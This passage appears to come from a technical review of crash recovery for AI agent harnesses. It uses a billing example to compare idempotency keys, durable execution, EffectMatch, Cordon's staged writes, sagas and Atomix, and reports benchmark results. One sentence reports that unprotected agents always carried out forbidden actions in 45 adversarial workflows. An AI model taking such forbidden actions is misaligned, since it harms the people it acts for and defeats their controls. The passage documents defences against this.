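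In a supplementary test of lost and delayed replies, designed after the first results were known, each simpler version repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials, all involving alerts or tickets. The other 34 trials involved case changes, which the service accepted only if the case still had its old status. The second attempt failed because the first had already changed the status. A payment service could protect B in the same way, without a key, by accepting a charge only while its invoice is unpaid.

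### The price of the full version

The safeguards made the runtime much slower. The table shows actions per second in trials without faults:

| Version | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 20.6 | 318.8 |
| Fail-closed | 21.5 | 319.2 |
| Logging | 11.7 | 163.2 |
| Full | 3.0 | 41.9 |

The full version ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest. The two columns don't allow a fair comparison of operating systems, because the machines differed and the Windows one wrote its output to a USB drive. On Windows, the median action took about 91 milliseconds longer in the full version than in the simplest, and the 95th-percentile time was 1.3 seconds longer. The typical delay would hardly matter for an agent whose model needs several seconds to choose each action, but it would matter more for a service that handles thousands of agents at once.

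The fail-closed version blocked all 100 unauthorised actions that the fail-open version carried out, and it was no slower.

Strict record-keeping can also hold up work that has succeeded. The full version marks an action as complete only after it has saved evidence of the result. When Xu caused those saves to fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. A storage fault on the harness's machine could therefore hold up the billing job even though the payment service had worked correctly. However, the full version detected all 89 confirmed cases of tampering, while the version without sealing detected none.

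The thousands of trials reuse 24 constructed cases, so they provide less evidence than thousands of independent cases would. Xu built both the runtime and the service it acted on, and a real payment service might handle keys less reliably.

### State that outlives the process

Xu's trials replayed fixed requests, so they can't show whether a good model could manage without the safeguards. Wang tested this with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each pair of runs used the same task, model and fault, and differed only in the tool's interface.

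One experiment interrupted a call while the tool still had a record of the job. The full interface let the agent use the job's identifier to check its status and continue, while the reduced one did not. Another experiment deleted the running process's in-memory state, and only the full interface kept a lasting copy. In both experiments, the agent recovered with the full interface and failed with the reduced one in all 72 pairs.

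The difference of 100 percentage points is unusually large, partly because Wang chose faults that the missing function was meant to handle. It shows that the models couldn't make up for missing state, but not how often such faults occur. The two functions also solve different problems. A job identifier lets the agent reconnect if the network connection drops during a batch of charges, but the identifier no longer refers to anything if the billing server kept the batch only in memory and then restarts.

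The benefits of other safeguards depended more on the model. Letting agents verify the final state reduced incorrect final reports by 35 percentage points for Qwen and 48 for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported more cautiously. Interfaces with idempotency and similar protections reduced duplicates by 57 points on average, though by less for GPT-5.6 Sol. In LIMBO, offering idempotency keys on every write also prevented most duplicates.

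### Replaying a job from its record

Durable execution keeps lasting state for the whole job. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains that the runtime records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, it reruns the program from the beginning, using the recorded results instead of repeating completed steps.

Suppose a kill comes during the charge to B:

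| Step | In the record | What happens on replay |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides to charge A | Reply | The runtime returns the saved reply |
| Charge A | Receipt | The runtime returns the saved receipt |
| The model decides to charge B | Reply | The runtime returns the saved reply |
| Charge B | No result | The runtime sends the request again |
| The model decides what to do next | Nothing | The runtime calls the model |

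A isn't charged twice, and the earlier decisions can't change because the model isn't called again for those steps. DBOS's *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* describes this as letting a workflow "remember" the agent's choices, which also helps developers reproduce bugs. It's still unclear whether B was charged, so that step needs an idempotency key or a lookup.

How much work the runtime repeats depends on the size of the steps. Restate's *why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* gives the example of a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after the email, restarting from the last checkpoint repeats the call and the email, because nothing recorded that they had happened. Restate sells a durable execution product, but the point holds for any harness. If an agent charges customers A, B and C in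 separate steps instead of one, an interruption leaves at most one customer's charge uncertain.

### Does durable execution only preserve mistakes?

Durable execution preserves an agent's progress whether or not that progress is still correct. The billing job shows three of the problems that *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* lists in its section "Durable is not the same as correct".

Facts can change while a job waits. The manager might approve the charge to B on Monday, and B might cancel the order on Wednesday. If the agent resumes on Friday, the record will still contain Monday's approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives a similar example, in which a company approves marking an invoice as paid, then blocklists the vendor before the agent acts.

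The code can change too. Suppose a developer releases a new version that opens the ticket before charging anyone. The first recorded result is A's receipt, but the first step is now opening the ticket. A runtime that matches results to steps by order might use the receipt as the result of the ticket step, or stop with an error.

Finally, an action can have effects that the agent never sees. In another example from *Beyond Approved Actions*, a database has a trigger, a rule that automatically makes a further change. When the agent marks an invoice as paid, the trigger adds a notification that nobody approved, and the call returns success. Durable execution then records that success, and the rest of the job relies on it.

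Durable execution, however, promises only to preserve progress. An agent without it would face the same cancelled order and the same trigger, and would also have lost its receipts. The harness can handle the first two problems by looking up the order and the approval again just before each charge, and by finishing old jobs with the version of the code that started them. Because a replay returns the saved result of an old lookup, just as it returns an old receipt, a developer has to place the new lookup after the wait, as a step that has not yet run.

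Unseen effects are harder to deal with, because the harness needs a way to observe everything the action changed.

### Comparing the result with the approval

*Beyond Approved Actions* presents EffectMatch, a runtime that checks an action's effects before accepting its result. For a database, it makes the change inside an open transaction and records every write, including those made by triggers. It commits the transaction if the writes match the changes the application had approved, and otherwise cancels it.

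The researchers tested EffectMatch on three public database tasks and added faults such as a hidden extra write, a missing row or an altered value. Ordinary transactions committed the wrong result in all 27 faulty runs, while EffectMatch rejected all 27 and still accepted all nine correct runs.

EffectMatch saves a verdict for later processes, and a restart experiment tested whether they followed it. The researchers ran 18 multistep tasks in six scenarios, five times each, and ended the process at different points. After each of the 540 runs, two new processes decided whether dependent work could continue. The table shows the four scenarios without a deliberate error, with 90 runs each:

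| When the process ended | Correct result saved | Verdict saved | Work continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| After normal completion | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Before saving the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the result, before the verdict | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| After the verdict | 90 | 90 | 90 |

No work continued from a missing or incorrect result. But in the third row, all 90 jobs stopped even though their results were correct, because the new processes could read a verdict but not reconstruct a missing one. Like Xu's version without reconciliation, the system avoids a wrong action but can't establish that the right one has already happened.

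In the two remaining scenarios, the task left out its first write. When the process then ended after saving its verdict, 35 of 90 runs still reached the correct final state. EffectMatch let those runs continue and rejected the other 55. A check of the call sequence alone would have rejected all 90.

EffectMatch also makes each approval valid for only one attempt. If a crash happens after an attempt has claimed its approval, the approval stays used, so a restored agent can't use it again. The drawback is that even a justified retry needs a new approval.

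On the same 18 tasks, the median run took 4.35 times as long as direct execution, but this added only about one millisecond. In PostgreSQL, checking that there was no unobserved route to other changes raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. These delays are short compared with a model call. The greater burden is probably specifying in advance exactly what each action may change. EffectMatch also can't cancel a payment that an outside company has already processed. In such cases, it can only check the result afterwards and stop the work that depends on it.

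### Holding actions back until the end

A harness can delay an action that it can't undo. With *staged writes*, the agent submits requests to charge A, B and C, but the harness only places them in an outbox and reports to the agent that they are queued. When the agent has finished, the harness checks the whole batch and sends the requests with their keys.

If something kills the agent while it is still working, nobody has paid, so starting over is safe. If the kill comes while the harness is emptying the outbox, it may again be unclear whether B paid. But the requests are now final, so the harness can resend them without a model. The disadvantage is that the agent has no receipts to put in the ticket, and it finds out too late that C's card doesn't work.

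Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a runtime that stages both kinds of change. The agent edits a shadow copy of the files, which the runtime can discard, while outside actions wait in an outbox. Cordon checks the task as a whole before it releases anything. Its rules for a restart depend on how far the task had got:

| State at the time of the crash | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
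| Task prepared, with no record of any command running | Cancels it |
| Some commands finished, others uncertain | Asks a person to review it |
| Final check under way | Repeats the check |
| Check passed, file changes not yet complete | Finishes if the staged files still match the plan, and otherwise rolls back |
| Outside action already sent | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

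The published tests don't show whether these rules work after a real crash, because none of them killed Cordon's own process. Chen and colleagues ran five scripted sequences three times each, rolling back a failed step in each run. The task could continue after all 15 rollbacks, which typically took four milliseconds. Git's ordinary restore and reset commands failed in all 15 trials because they left newly created files behind.

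The main evaluation of Cordon tested security. In 45 workflows designed to lead to a forbidden action, an unprotected agent always carried out the action, and Cordon always stopped it. When a person approved every request, the average task took 31 seconds, including the wait for approval, compared with 26 seconds without Cordon. Cordon protects only tools whose effects it can observe.

### Undoing what has already happened

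Some actions can't wait, because a later step needs their result. A harness can handle these with a *saga*, a method Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating action.

Suppose the company wants to charge all three customers or none:

1. The harness charges A and saves the refund that would undo it.
2. It does the same for B.
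3. C's card fails, so the job can't finish.
4. The harness refunds B and then A, in reverse order.

The email has to come last because nothing can undo it. The refunds are also side effects, so each needs its own key in case a crash interrupts the compensation. The harness has to check whether an uncertain charge went through before refunding it. None of the practical systems that Hapuarachchi examined offered this kind of compensation.

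*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with staging. A developer labels each tool by what can be done about its effects. Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately and keeps a compensation ready, but it holds irreversible ones until the whole group of actions can go ahead. It also waits until no earlier work on the same resource can still arrive, so two agents can't act on conflicting versions of an order.

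In one experiment, a workflow tried to send an email and then had to be abandoned for one of five reasons, such as a tool failure or a timeout. An email that went out anyway counted as an error.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool labelled wrongly | 300 |

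Compensation alone did badly because the email had usually gone out before the workflow failed. The last row shows how much Atomix depends on correct labels, which many public tools lack. Two other methods also sent no emails by mistake, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix had a smaller advantage in ordinary tasks. Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 handle customer requests from τ-bench while 30% of tool calls hit a fault. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving damage behind, restoring a checkpoint and replaying completed 16, and no other method completed more than two. Staging is therefore most useful for jobs that contain an irreversible action, and simple replay may be enough for the rest.

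These faults were errors in individual tool calls, and the agent kept running. Atomix saves its keys so it can recognise duplicates after a crash, but the researchers checked this only with unit tests, which test small pieces of code separately. They don't claim that Atomix guarantees exactly-once effects after a crash.

Atomix also can't make several irreversible actions succeed or fail together, because that would need a shared commit between the services. If the billing job ended with emails to two managers and the second kept failing, Atomix would retry a limited number of times, then stop and give the operator a record of which email went out.
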